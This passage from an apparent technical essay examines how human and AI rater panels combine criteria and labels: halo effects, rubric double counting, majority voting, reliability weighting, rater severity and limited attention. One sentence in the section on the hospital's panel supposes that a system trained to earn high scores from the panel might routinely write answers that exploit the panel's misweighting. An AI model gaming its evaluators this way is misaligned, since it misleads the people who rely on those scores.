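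Dawes and Wainer both require the user to know which direction is good for every criterion. Reversing the confidence scale turns the weights 3 and −1 into 3 and 1, but it also turns a correlation of 0.5 into −0.5. The equally weighted total then correlates 0.76 with the total weighted 3 and 1, instead of 0.96. Both arguments assume that the criteria are not negatively correlated once they all point the right way.

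Negative correlations are common on shortlists. Once someone has discarded every option that another beats on all criteria, each remaining option is better than the others in some respects and worse in others. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* analyses how much incorrect weights worsen decisions when criteria are negatively correlated. Dawes gives an example of such a shortlist, though he doesn't draw this lesson from it. When Denver's police were choosing ammunition, only eight bullets were left after excluding every bullet that another beat on both stopping power and risk of harm. Any weights would have picked one of these eight, but which one depended on the weights.

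For the hospital's panel, average results improve as the criteria become more correlated, but they can hide a large error on a single answer. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the correlation between the target and the scores produced by the hurried raters' shared weights rises from 0.80 to 0.96. The average squared error of nine raters falls from 0.506 to 0.326, and r falls from 0.47 to 0.35. Yet the pleasant answer that leaves out a warning still gets a score 1.55 too high, because its criterion scores haven't changed. If scores are normally distributed, misweighting causes an error that large in about one answer in 100 at ρ = 0 and one in 4,000 at ρ = 0.5.

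A test on 500 ordinary answers would probably contain no such case, so the panel would look almost as good as a careful rater. It would look clearly worse if a new system routinely wrote that kind of answer, as a system trained to earn high scores from the panel might.

### Raters who mix the criteria together

Whether raters can judge each criterion separately is an empirical question. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 texts, mostly from four AI models, that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition or an unjustified refusal. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then pooled four annotations per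 text and used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

Six of the ten types affected the overall score, and refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the material in the request lowered it much less. The other four types occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study can't show whether raters care about them. The overall scores were already averages of four annotations, so pooling had not given factual accuracy as much weight as most developers would want.

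The raters probably cared more about factual errors than the low weight suggests, though. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and random mistakes in measuring a predictor pull its fitted weight towards zero. Some of the people giving overall scores may also have cared about errors but failed to notice them, in which case their scores still wouldn't reflect those errors.

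Hosking and colleagues then tested for halo directly by showing raters some texts alongside the wrong request, such as an accurate product description presented as the reply to an unrelated question. Raters correctly marked these texts down for relevance and left their scores for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Their poor overall impression of the texts had evidently affected their answers to separate questions.

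Style had a similar effect. In a further experiment with 1,500 texts, hidden instructions made the AI models write more or less assertively, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. In hesitant texts, they reported a higher rate of factual errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found a lower rate. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their annotations are an imperfect standard, but general strictness can't easily explain why the two groups' rates moved in opposite directions. The result also implies that raters can share a halo effect, in which case a panel of raters who all trust confident prose will make the same mistakes about the same texts.

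Asking about one criterion at a time is an obvious precaution. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) measured how much difference it makes. Workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, workers scored all five criteria together. In the other, each task covered one criterion, and tasks for different criteria appeared on different days.

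The average ratings hardly changed, but workers who scored everything together gave more similar scores across the criteria. The variance across criteria in one worker's ratings of one text fell by 37% for the reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and by 28% for the profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404).

Some of this has causes other than the halo effect. Workers who scored everything together also avoided extreme ratings, and the variance between texts fell by 21% and 11%. Changes in mood also affect ratings given on different days, but not those given in one sitting. The larger drop across criteria still suggests a real halo effect. Separate tasks wouldn't eliminate it, since a reader can form an overall impression while answering a single question. They also cost twice as much, at ten cents per text instead of five.

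Halo limits how much a detailed rubric helps. Suppose slips add a variance of 0.5 to each of five criterion scores, and the rater's overall impression adds another 0.4 that all five share. Averaging the scores cuts the variance from slips to 0.1 but leaves the variance from the impression at 0.4, so five scores from one rater are far from five independent measurements.

Ito and Kashima also tried to remove the halo afterwards. Their statistical model gives each rater a separate impression of each text and estimates these impressions along with the text's quality. They fitted it to the joint ratings of five to ten workers and compared the results with the average of 100 separate ratings. For the reviews, the fullest version of the model always estimated general quality better than a version without impressions, raising the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 with five workers and from 0.31 to 0.60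 with ten. For the profiles the results were mixed, and with six workers the correction reduced the correlation from 0.73 to 0.67. The method can only correct impressions that differ between raters, because it would treat an impression they all share as true quality.

### Double counting in rubrics

Many developers now have an AI model check answers against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and often an AI model writes the rubric too. Several criteria in such a rubric tend to measure the same quality. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about longer opening hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but a less informative answer scores higher because it gives a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria. When a rubric weights all its criteria equally, a quality counts once for each criterion that measures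 it.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare treating correlated criteria as independent to a doctor treating two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. In their method, an AI model proposes criteria after seeing eight sample answers, and splits any criterion that more than two of the samples satisfy into finer ones. The method then discards criteria that overlap with existing ones or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. To set the weights, it "whitens" the criterion scores, transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, and then adds them up with equal weight.

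If m criteria are near-duplicates and unrelated to the rest of the rubric, whitening gives each a weight of about 1/√m relative to a criterion that stands alone, so together they count for about √m instead of m. In a rubric with one criterion for benefits, one for drawbacks and three for the recommendation, an answer that only makes the recommendation would earn about 1.73 points instead of 3, and would lose to an answer that covers only benefits and drawbacks, which earns 2. Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it, because the three recommendation criteria measure one quality and should together count for 1.

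Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which the judge must pick the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric that an AI model had written without seeing any answers. With the improved criteria, it reached 70.0% using equal weights and 73.3% using whitening, so most of the gain came from better criteria. The 3.3 points from whitening amount to about 12 pairs and could be partly luck, but whitening also added 2.5 points on a set of 10,200 human preferences, where chance is a much less likely explanation.

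Whitening uses only the correlations between criteria, which don't show why two criteria are correlated. Two criteria may be correlated because they restate the same requirement, so one is redundant. But accuracy and safety may be correlated because the same systems do well on both, and a hospital would still want each to count in full. Whitening reduces the weights in both cases.

Yang and colleagues set the weights by importance instead. An AI model compares every pair of criteria, in both orders, and decides which is more important for the question. The method collects these decisions in a matrix of ratios and computes the weights that fit it best, which form its principal eigenvector. If the decisions contradict one another too much, the model compares the pairs again. Yang and colleagues tried several weighting methods on the same criteria and yes-or-no verdicts, so only the weights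 differed. The table shows how often three of these methods picked the answer that the benchmark labels as better.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Whitening | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
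| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Importance weights beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, and whitening by 0.2 to 1.8. The researchers chose two settings of their method separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results, although the results were stable across a range of settings. Dawes and Wainer would have expected gains of about this size, because equal weights are already close to the best available and better weights change the verdict in a small minority of cases.

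The gains were sometimes larger when the scores were used for training. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a length-adjusted win rate of 16.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Training raised this to 19.1% with equal weights, 20.4% with whitening and 23.5% with importance weights. After training with the same three methods, the stronger Qwen3-4B had win rates of 43.7%, 45.8% and 46.4%.

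Importance weights don't solve double counting by themselves. If the model rates three near-identical criteria as important as the others, every criterion gets equal weight and the repeated quality still counts three times. With 20 criteria, the method also needs 380 comparisons per round, and Yang and colleagues caution that in fields such as healthcare the model may lack the domain knowledge to judge importance. A person who knows the field could merge the duplicates and set the weights directly.

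## What is lost when several ratings become one label

A majority vote gives the same verdict for a narrow split as for a unanimous panel, so a model trained on the verdicts can't learn which cases were close. The alternative is to keep each rater's label and fit one model to all of the labels.

Developers usually train a reward model on each labeled comparison as a separate example, and fit the model to all of them together. When they collect only one label per comparison, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did, there is no majority vote to take, and the labels are combined only in fitting the model.

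How much information is lost by merging ratings depends on the type of label. If raters give numerical scores and every case has the same number of raters, least squares finds the same weights from the average scores as from the separate ones. With yes-or-no labels, a count such as "8 of 15 approved" is as good as the separate labels if the raters are interchangeable, but a single yes-or-no verdict is not. If some raters are more reliable or more severe than others, the count is not enough either, because it doesn't show who gave which label.

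### Why 16 votes can be worth four labels

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculated what a majority vote costs. In the simplest version of their model, each rater approves a case with probability

1/(1 + e^(−w·x))

where x is the list of the case's scores and w is a list of weights that all the raters share. A case with a weighted score of 0 has a 50% chance of approval, a score of 1 gives 73%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. Given a case's scores, the raters label it independently.

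Cheng and colleagues compare estimating w by logistic regression on every label with estimating it on only the majority verdict for each case. They measure the error in the direction of w, which reflects the relative importance of the criteria. With k raters per case and many cases, the variance of this error falls as 1/k when the regression uses all the labels, but only as 1/√k when it uses the verdicts.

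The difference arises in four steps:

1. A label is informative about the weights only if it could have gone either way. Its information is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the chance of approval. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but less than 0.05 when p is 95%.
2. Voting makes outcomes more predictable. If 60% of raters would approve an answer, a majority of 15 approves it 79% of the time. If 70% would approve it, the majority does so 95% of the time.
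3. With k voters, the verdict is uncertain only if p is within about 1/√k of one half.
4. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of cases this close to the boundary is also about 1/√k. The verdicts therefore preserve the information from k labels in only 1/√k of the cases, which is equivalent to √k labels per case.

By this reasoning, 16 votes are worth roughly four separate labels, and 100 votes roughly ten. The exact numbers depend on the raters' accuracy. Under a normal approximation in this model, 16 votes are worth about ten labels if the raters are barely better than guessing, six if they are right 68% of the time, and four if they are right 84% of the time. Voting therefore wastes more of the labels when the raters are more accurate.

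The loss also depends on how many cases are close calls. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β, where the share of cases with p within ε of one half shrinks in proportion to ε^β. With votes, the variance falls as 1/k^(1−β/2). The table leaves out constant factors.

| β | Kind of problem | Labels that 16 votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | Most cases are close calls | nearly 16 |
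| 0.5 | Many close calls | 8 |
| 1 | Normally distributed scores | 4 |
| 1.5 | Few close calls | 2 |
| 2 | Very few close calls | 1 |

When β is above 2, adding raters makes the weights fitted to verdicts less accurate, because the verdicts then follow the rule so closely that many different sets of weights fit all of them and the regression becomes unstable. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no other method using only the verdicts can improve on these rates.

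Training on verdicts also makes a model overconfident. An answer that 70% of raters would approve wins a majority of 15 about 95% of the time, so a model trained on the verdicts will estimate the answer's chance of approval at around 95%. This could badly mislead a hospital that wanted to send only answers nearly every reader would accept. Correcting the estimate requires knowing how many raters voted and how their approval depends on a case's scores, which can't be determined from the verdicts alone.

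### When voting is the safer choice

The advantage of separate labels depends on the right model of how people label. The logistic curve implies that raters almost never make mistakes on obvious cases, but real raters may click the wrong button on one obvious case in ten.

If the assumed curve is wrong, only part of the full-label method's variance still falls as 1/k. The rest depends on the gap between the assumed and actual curves, and more raters per case don't reduce it. The verdicts still improve at their slower rate of 1/√k, because the majority of many raters nearly always corrects slips on obvious cases. Under Cheng and colleagues' assumptions, both methods still find the right direction if there are enough cases.

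With a small panel, voting beats the full-label method only if the labelling model is fairly bad. Suppose the variance with k raters is 0.1 + 1/k using all their labels and 1/√k using only their verdicts. With nine raters, the full-label method has the lower variance, 0.21 compared with 0.33. Voting becomes better only at about 79 raters. For voting to be better with nine, the fixed term would have to be more than 0.22 instead of 0.1.

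A third option is to learn the curve from the data. The analyst first roughly estimates the weights, for example from a small part of the data, then estimates how each rater's approval rate rises with the weighted score, and finally refits the weights using these curves and all the labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that this restores the 1/k rate if the estimated curves converge on the real ones.

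All of these results assume that the raters share one set of weights and don't make the same errors on particular cases. If the raters all misweight the criteria in the same way, keeping every label doesn't correct the error, because it is already part of w.

### Experiments with separate labels and verdicts

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak. Each photograph had labels from 39 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers used a neural network to reduce each photograph to 25 features and tried panels of 1 to 35 raters, repeating the experiment 100 times. Both methods improved as the panel grew, but the one that used all the labels made fewer errors and gave better estimates of how many raters would choose each species.

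However, the errors in this experiment are disagreements with the raters, who were often wrong. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of pooling methods on the same photographs, the majority vote misidentified 21% of the birds. The experiment therefore shows that separate labels predict raters' answers better, but it doesn't show whether they also improve bird identification.

A second dataset had about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles. More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, which can be combined into one without losing information. The two methods performed about equally well on the full set, but using all the labels was better on the 441 images where at most 90% of the labellers agreed. The theory predicts a larger gap on easier problems, and the results on the full set don't show this.

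The largest experiment used 60,000 images and replaced the human raters with a neural network whose accuracy the researchers could adjust. The method that used all the labels had the lowest error, majority voting had the highest, and two methods that estimate the raters' reliability, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, were in between. Both of these did better when they passed on a probability for each possible answer instead of only the most likely one. The test favoured the method that used all the labels, because the experiment's design guaranteed that its model of the raters was correct.

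### Spending votes only where they are needed

Voting can also waste labels by correcting errors equally thoroughly in every case. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where the goal is to find a rule that, with high probability, has an error below a chosen limit. In the paper's basic setting, about 70% of the raters are perfect and the other 30% may answer in any way, even maliciously.

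Asking enough raters about each case can make every majority verdict almost certainly right, but the number of raters per case must grow with the dataset, because each extra case is another chance for a wrong verdict. By a standard bound, a 99% chance that every verdict is right takes 144 raters per case for 1,000 cases and 231 for a million. Labelling each case once usually works when errors are random, but Awasthi and colleagues have no efficient learning method that can cope with arbitrary mistakes.

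Their solution alternates between labelling and learning. For a final error of 1%, it works as follows:

1. Collect large votes on a small set of cases and fit a rule that is right 95% of the time.
2. Check this rule on a large set of new cases by asking one rater at a time. Stop as soon as most of the answers so far agree with the rule. If this hasn't happened after a set number of raters, put the case aside as a probable mistake.
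3. Collect large votes on the cases put aside and on a small random sample. Fit another rule to a mixture of these cases in which the original rule is wrong half the time.
4. Collect large votes on a small set of cases where the two rules disagree, and fit a final rule to them.
5. Judge new cases by a majority vote of the three rules.

If each rule is wrong at most 5% of the time on the kind of cases used to fit it, the majority vote of the three rules is wrong at most 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³, or about 0.7%, of the time.

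Checking a case takes few raters when the rule is right about it. Let N be the average number of raters needed before correct answers outnumber wrong ones by one. If the first rater is wrong (a 30% chance), correct answers have to gain two on the wrong ones, which takes 2N more raters on average. So N = 1 + 0.3 × 2N, which gives N = 2.5. Votes that take many raters are needed only for sets of cases large enough to fit a 95% accurate rule, which are much smaller than the set needed for 99% accuracy. If the permitted error is small enough, the average number of labels per case stays below a constant, however large the dataset. No rater has to label more than one case.

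If fewer than half the raters are perfect, a few answers from an expert can compensate. Awasthi and colleagues call these "golden queries". They ask the expert about a case on which the raters are divided, because such cases make good tests, and afterwards use only the raters who got it right. One golden query is enough if 40% of the raters are perfect, and at most 20 are needed if 10% are. This uses the careful rater to test the panel, which labels most of the cases.

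The assumption of perfect raters is hard to satisfy in work with many criteria, because a single wrong weight will eventually lead to a wrong verdict. Without this assumption, Awasthi and colleagues cannot guarantee an accurate rule, but they can still find the good raters if most are good. Suppose good raters are wrong on at most 2% of cases and bad ones on at least 8%. Two good raters then disagree on at most 4% of cases, while a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 6%. The method links raters who disagree on fewer than 5% of cases and selects the largest linked group. If most raters had the same wrong weights, the method would select them and reject the careful minority.

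### Sharing labels between hospitals

An organisation that can afford careful labels may still need them for many kinds of cases. In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) consider k hospitals that have different patients but want to learn the same rule. In their basic model every label is correct, so the difficulty comes from the variety of cases and not from raters' mistakes. If each hospital learns the rule by itself, the k hospitals together need k times as many labels as one.

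Sharing reduces this to a multiple that grows with the logarithm of k. The hospitals pool a sample of cases and fit a rule whose average error across hospitals is a quarter of the permitted limit. At least half the hospitals must then have an error of no more than half the limit, or the average would be higher. Each hospital tests the rule on some of its own cases. Hospitals where the error is low enough keep the rule, and the rest pool new cases and try again. With 100 hospitals, this takes about seven rounds.

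This procedure can give different rules to different hospitals. To find a single rule that works at all of them, Blum and colleagues' method needs a multiple that grows as (ln k)². Chen, Zhang and Zhou (*Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, 2018) reduced this to ln k and showed that, under mild conditions, no method can avoid a multiple of that order. For 100 hospitals, ln k is 4.6, but the theorems omit constant factors and assume the number of hospitals doesn't greatly exceed the complexity of the rule. Careful labelling therefore takes less work per organisation when several share a target. If one hospital cares more about tone and another about safety, they don't share a rule, and the result doesn't apply.

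### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

Some raters on a panel are usually better than others, but the correct answers needed to identify them are often missing. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together.

Suppose raters A, B and C say whether each of 80 answers is safe. All three agree on 43 answers, A alone dissents on 7, B alone on 15 and C alone on 15. To keep the example small, assume that half the answers are safe and that each rater has one accuracy for safe and unsafe answers alike. The procedure has four steps:

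1. Treat the majority verdicts as provisionally correct.
2. Calculate how often each rater matches them. A matches 73 of 80 (91%), while B and C each match 65 (81%).
3. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each verdict is to be right. When A dissents, either B and C are right and A is wrong, which has a relative probability of 0.8125² × 0.0875 = 0.058, or the reverse, at 0.1875² × 0.9125 = 0.032. The majority therefore has a 64% chance of being right.
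4. Recalculate each rater's accuracy, counting each verdict according to its probability, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

In this example, A's accuracy settles at 95% and the other two at 75%.

| Who dissents | Answers | Chance that the majority is right, first pass | Chance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 43 | 99% | 99% |
| A | 7 | 64% | 32% |
| B | 15 | 91% | 95% |
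| C | 15 | 91% | 95% |

From the fourth pass onwards, A's label outweighs the other two combined. The procedure has identified a relatively careful rater without using any correct answers.

The full Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to choose each label for each true answer. It can therefore represent a rater who approves nearly everything. The repeated calculation, known as expectation maximisation, can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so a good starting point matters.

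Ibrahim and colleagues report results on three sets of labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Compared with a plain vote, Dawid–Skene reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on judgements from the Text Retrieval Conference, from 21.3% to 12.0% on the bird photographs, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on whether one text implies another. Another sophisticated method, which passes messages between raters and items, was wrong on 39.8% of the text pairs, almost four times the error rate of a plain vote.

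Having many criteria makes reliability much harder to estimate. A rater who is reliable on one criterion may not be on another, so accuracy must be estimated separately for each rater on each criterion. With k raters and d criteria, this requires k·d numbers. Nine raters and five criteria require 45, and 30 raters and 40 criteria require 1,200. A full confusion matrix on a five-point scale has 20 free numbers, so using one for each rater and criterion requires 900 for the smaller panel.

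Each of these numbers has to be estimated from data. Even when the correct answers are known, estimating an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 64 cases, and with 20 cases the standard error is nine points. Without correct answers, the estimates are less precise. When each rater has labelled only a few cases, equal weights may work better than estimated ones, for the same reason that equal weights on the criteria can beat fitted ones. Bayesian versions of the model reduce the problem by combining each rater's data with prior assumptions about how accurate raters tend to be.

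### When raters share mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. It estimates reliability from agreement, so raters who make the same mistakes look reliable.

Suppose raters A and B both trust confident prose. They always give the same label as each other and are right 75% of the time. Rater C checks the facts, makes independent errors and is right 95% of the time. C agrees with the pair when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of the time. The simple version of Dawid–Skene fits this pattern perfectly by estimating that A and B are never wrong and that C is right 72.5% of the time. More cases would only make these false estimates look more certain. Shared errors also help explain why more sophisticated weighting recovered so little of the accuracy lost by Kohli's panel of AI raters.

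Some methods try to detect such groups. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that groups raters whose labels are unusually strongly correlated. It then estimates a collective answer for each group, using Dawid–Skene or a similar method, and combines these answers as if each group were a single rater. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, adding the grouping step made the methods more accurate. The simulated raters did fall into separate groups, but real raters may not.

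In the example, this method would count A and B as one vote, so they could no longer outvote C. But with only two votes, the rate of agreement doesn't show which is more accurate. A third group with independent errors could show this, as could some cases with known answers. On 20 such cases, C would typically get 19 right and the pair 15. If every group makes the same mistake, such as trusting confident prose, grouping the raters won't reveal it, and only the known cases can help.

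### Severe and lenient raters

A rater's severity can matter even if that rater ranks cases perfectly. If every rater scores every case, severity doesn't affect comparisons, because a harsh rater lowers every score. But when different raters score different cases, a case can get a low score only because it went to a harsh rater.

Educational testing has long used statistical models to correct for this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI outputs. For each pair of neighbouring grades, such as "fair" and "good", the model sets

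log(probability of the higher grade / probability of the lower grade) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Here each output has a quality, each criterion a difficulty and each rater a severity. Each pair of grades has a threshold, which can differ between raters to account for habits such as avoiding both ends of the scale. Suppose an output has a quality of 1, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3. When choosing between the two grades, a rater of average severity (0) gives the higher one 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 38% of the time.

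The model can separate severity from quality only if raters overlap. If one rater scores only the first system's answers and another scores only the second's, a difference of one point could come from the systems or from the raters. If severity is a concern, a study that collects one label per case therefore needs some overlap, either some cases that raters share or raters who each score answers from several systems.

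Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used ratings that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on four criteria. The sources included AI models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe, and one severe rater also tended to use the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, a model called T5 scored highest among the AI models. After correction for these rater differences, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries.

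This reversal is weak evidence about which system was best. The researchers fitted a separate model to each source because they couldn't estimate a single model for all of them. Each model estimates severity relative to the raters who scored that source, so corrected scores from different sources may not be on the same scale. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept.

The correction also can't detect whether the panel as a whole is too generous, since it measures each rater against the others. It helps more when raters differ more in severity, so it would probably matter more for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists than for Borgohain and Mariathas's physicians.

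### Choosing whom to ask

Knowledge about the raters can also help decide who should label the next case. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, developed a method that chooses a rater for each comparison. In their model, a rater prefers the better of two items with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βg))

where g is the difference in value between the items and β, here, is the rater's consistency. A rater with a β of zero guesses, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better item.

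The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. For each pair of items, it calculates how much closer each rater's answer is expected to move this distribution to the true weights, and selects the rater with the largest expected improvement. Barnett and colleagues prove that the distribution converges on the true weights as the number of random comparisons grows. In their experiments, choosing raters this way worked better than always asking the most consistent one.

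A less consistent rater is often more informative. Suppose one pair of items differs in value by 0.5 and another by 1. A rater with a β of 10 picks the better item more than 99% of the time in both pairs, so we can learn from this rater's choices which items are better but not by how much. A rater with a β of 1 picks the better item 62% of the time in the first pair and 73% of the time in the second. Over many comparisons, we can tell from these rates that the second gap is larger.

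This works only if each rater's consistency is known in advance, as the method assumes, and mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. A rater who overvalues confident prose may pick the worse answer even when the gap is large, and those choices would count as evidence that the confident answer is better. The inconsistent rater's advantage also depends on asking only which item is better. A careful rater who could say how much better it is would provide the same information directly.

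## What makes one rater careful

A rater can err by overlooking a difference that matters or by judging a different quality from the one intended. Buying more labels of the same kind is an expensive way to correct the first error and does not correct the second.

### Attention and the number of labels

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models attention with the same curve that Barnett and colleagues use for consistency. A rater prefers the better of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βδ)), where δ is the difference in value. Here β is an attention factor that can vary between comparisons. It is high when the answers differ in spelling, which anyone can see, and low when they differ in whether a drug dose is correct, unless the rater looks the dose up. The curve comes from an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort,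 and β is one divided by the effort the information takes.

When βδ is small, the probability of a correct choice is about 1/2 + βδ/4. Among n independent labels, correct choices therefore outnumber wrong ones by about nβδ/2 on average, with random variation of about √n. This lead exceeds the variation when n is greater than 4/(β²δ²). Xing proves that any method of analyzing the labels needs at least 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²) of them to keep the risk of picking the wrong answer at or below α.

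The table shows how many raters a majority vote needs to be right 95% of the time when δ is 1 and the raters err independently.

| Attention, β | Chance that one rater is right | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 |
| 0.25 | 56% | about 170 |
| 0.1 | 52% | about 1,080 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

Halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of raters needed. If raters pay no attention, their labels are random and contain no information about which answer is better, however many labels there are.

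As long as βδ is small, one careful label is worth k hurried ones if the careful rater's attention is √k times as high. In the hospital's case, one person who spends eighteen minutes on an answer matches nine people who spend two minutes each if the extra time triples attention, even if the nine make fully independent errors. Attention would triple if it rose with the square root of time. If it rose in proportion to time, the careful label would be worth 81 hurried ones. Xing leaves the real relationship between time and attention to future experiments. The benefit of more attention must also shrink eventually, because a rater who already picks the better answer 99% of the time has little room to improve.

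People differ a lot in sensitivity, at least on simple tasks. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters set the size of each difference, β can be estimated for each person. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. On the smallest differences, these values correspond to 61% and 94% accuracy. About 45 people like the least sensitive participant, voting independently, would be as accurate as the most sensitive one. These numbers depend on eyesight and effort as well as attention, and judging bars is much simpler than judging medical advice.

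### Close cases and hidden differences

If raters split almost evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better for a reason few people notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden.

If two answers differ in value by δ = 0.2 and raters give them full attention (β = 1), about 55% of raters will prefer the better one. If δ is 2 but β is only 0.1, the share is the same. The standard reward model for comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes the same β everywhere, so it estimates the same small gap for both pairs. It would then score an answer with a dangerous but inconspicuous mistake almost as high as a safe one. Keeping every rater's label separate doesn't help, because the labels depend only on the product βδ.

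Separating the two cases requires another kind of evidence, and response time is one candidate. In the experiment with the bars, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. But that experiment had no concealed differences. Someone who misses a wrong dose may decide quickly and confidently, so it isn't clear that timing would expose such mistakes. A more direct test is to give a careful rater a sample of the evenly split cases and see how often one answer is clearly better.

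### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The table uses the larger of the scales that Xing considers.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Share who prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
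| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score. If every pair is compared equally often, the scores rank the answers by overall win rate. In one example, answer A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 88%. B's overall win rate is then 64%, compared with 60% for A, so the model ranks B first even though A usually beats it. The fitted scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B gets too much credit because its advantage over C is more obvious than either of A's advantages. Collecting more labels would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

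A rater with low but even attention would avoid this error. If β were 0.2 for all three pairs, the majorities would be narrow, but A would still come first given enough labels. So being careful partly means spreading attention evenly, including over criteria that take effort to check.

Uneven attention sometimes shows in the data. One answer's advantage over another is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer it. With even attention, A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C equals A's advantage over C. In the example, the first two add up to 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the third is only 0.4.

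Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from pairs of AI models. The mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced them (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could explain the difference, but so could combining votes from different people on different questions. The result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Finding no more mismatches than expected by chance wouldn't prove that raters were attentive either. If everyone slightly prefers a familiar format, that preference adds up perfectly across pairs, so the test can't detect it.

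### Consistent ratings of the wrong quality

A rater can also pay close attention to the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both might repeat their own scores on the same answers a month later, which would show that they are reliable, but at most one is measuring what the developer meant.

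Many raters are not even consistent with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets in which the same person had rated very similar prompts or conversations on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of these pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and that of a reworded version at 0.

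A consistent rater is not necessarily a careful one. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, because scores that near the top of the scale can't differ much. In the dataset of harm ratings, dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, because the consistent raters' scores were about 13 points higher on average. That doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

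### The two panels in SummEval

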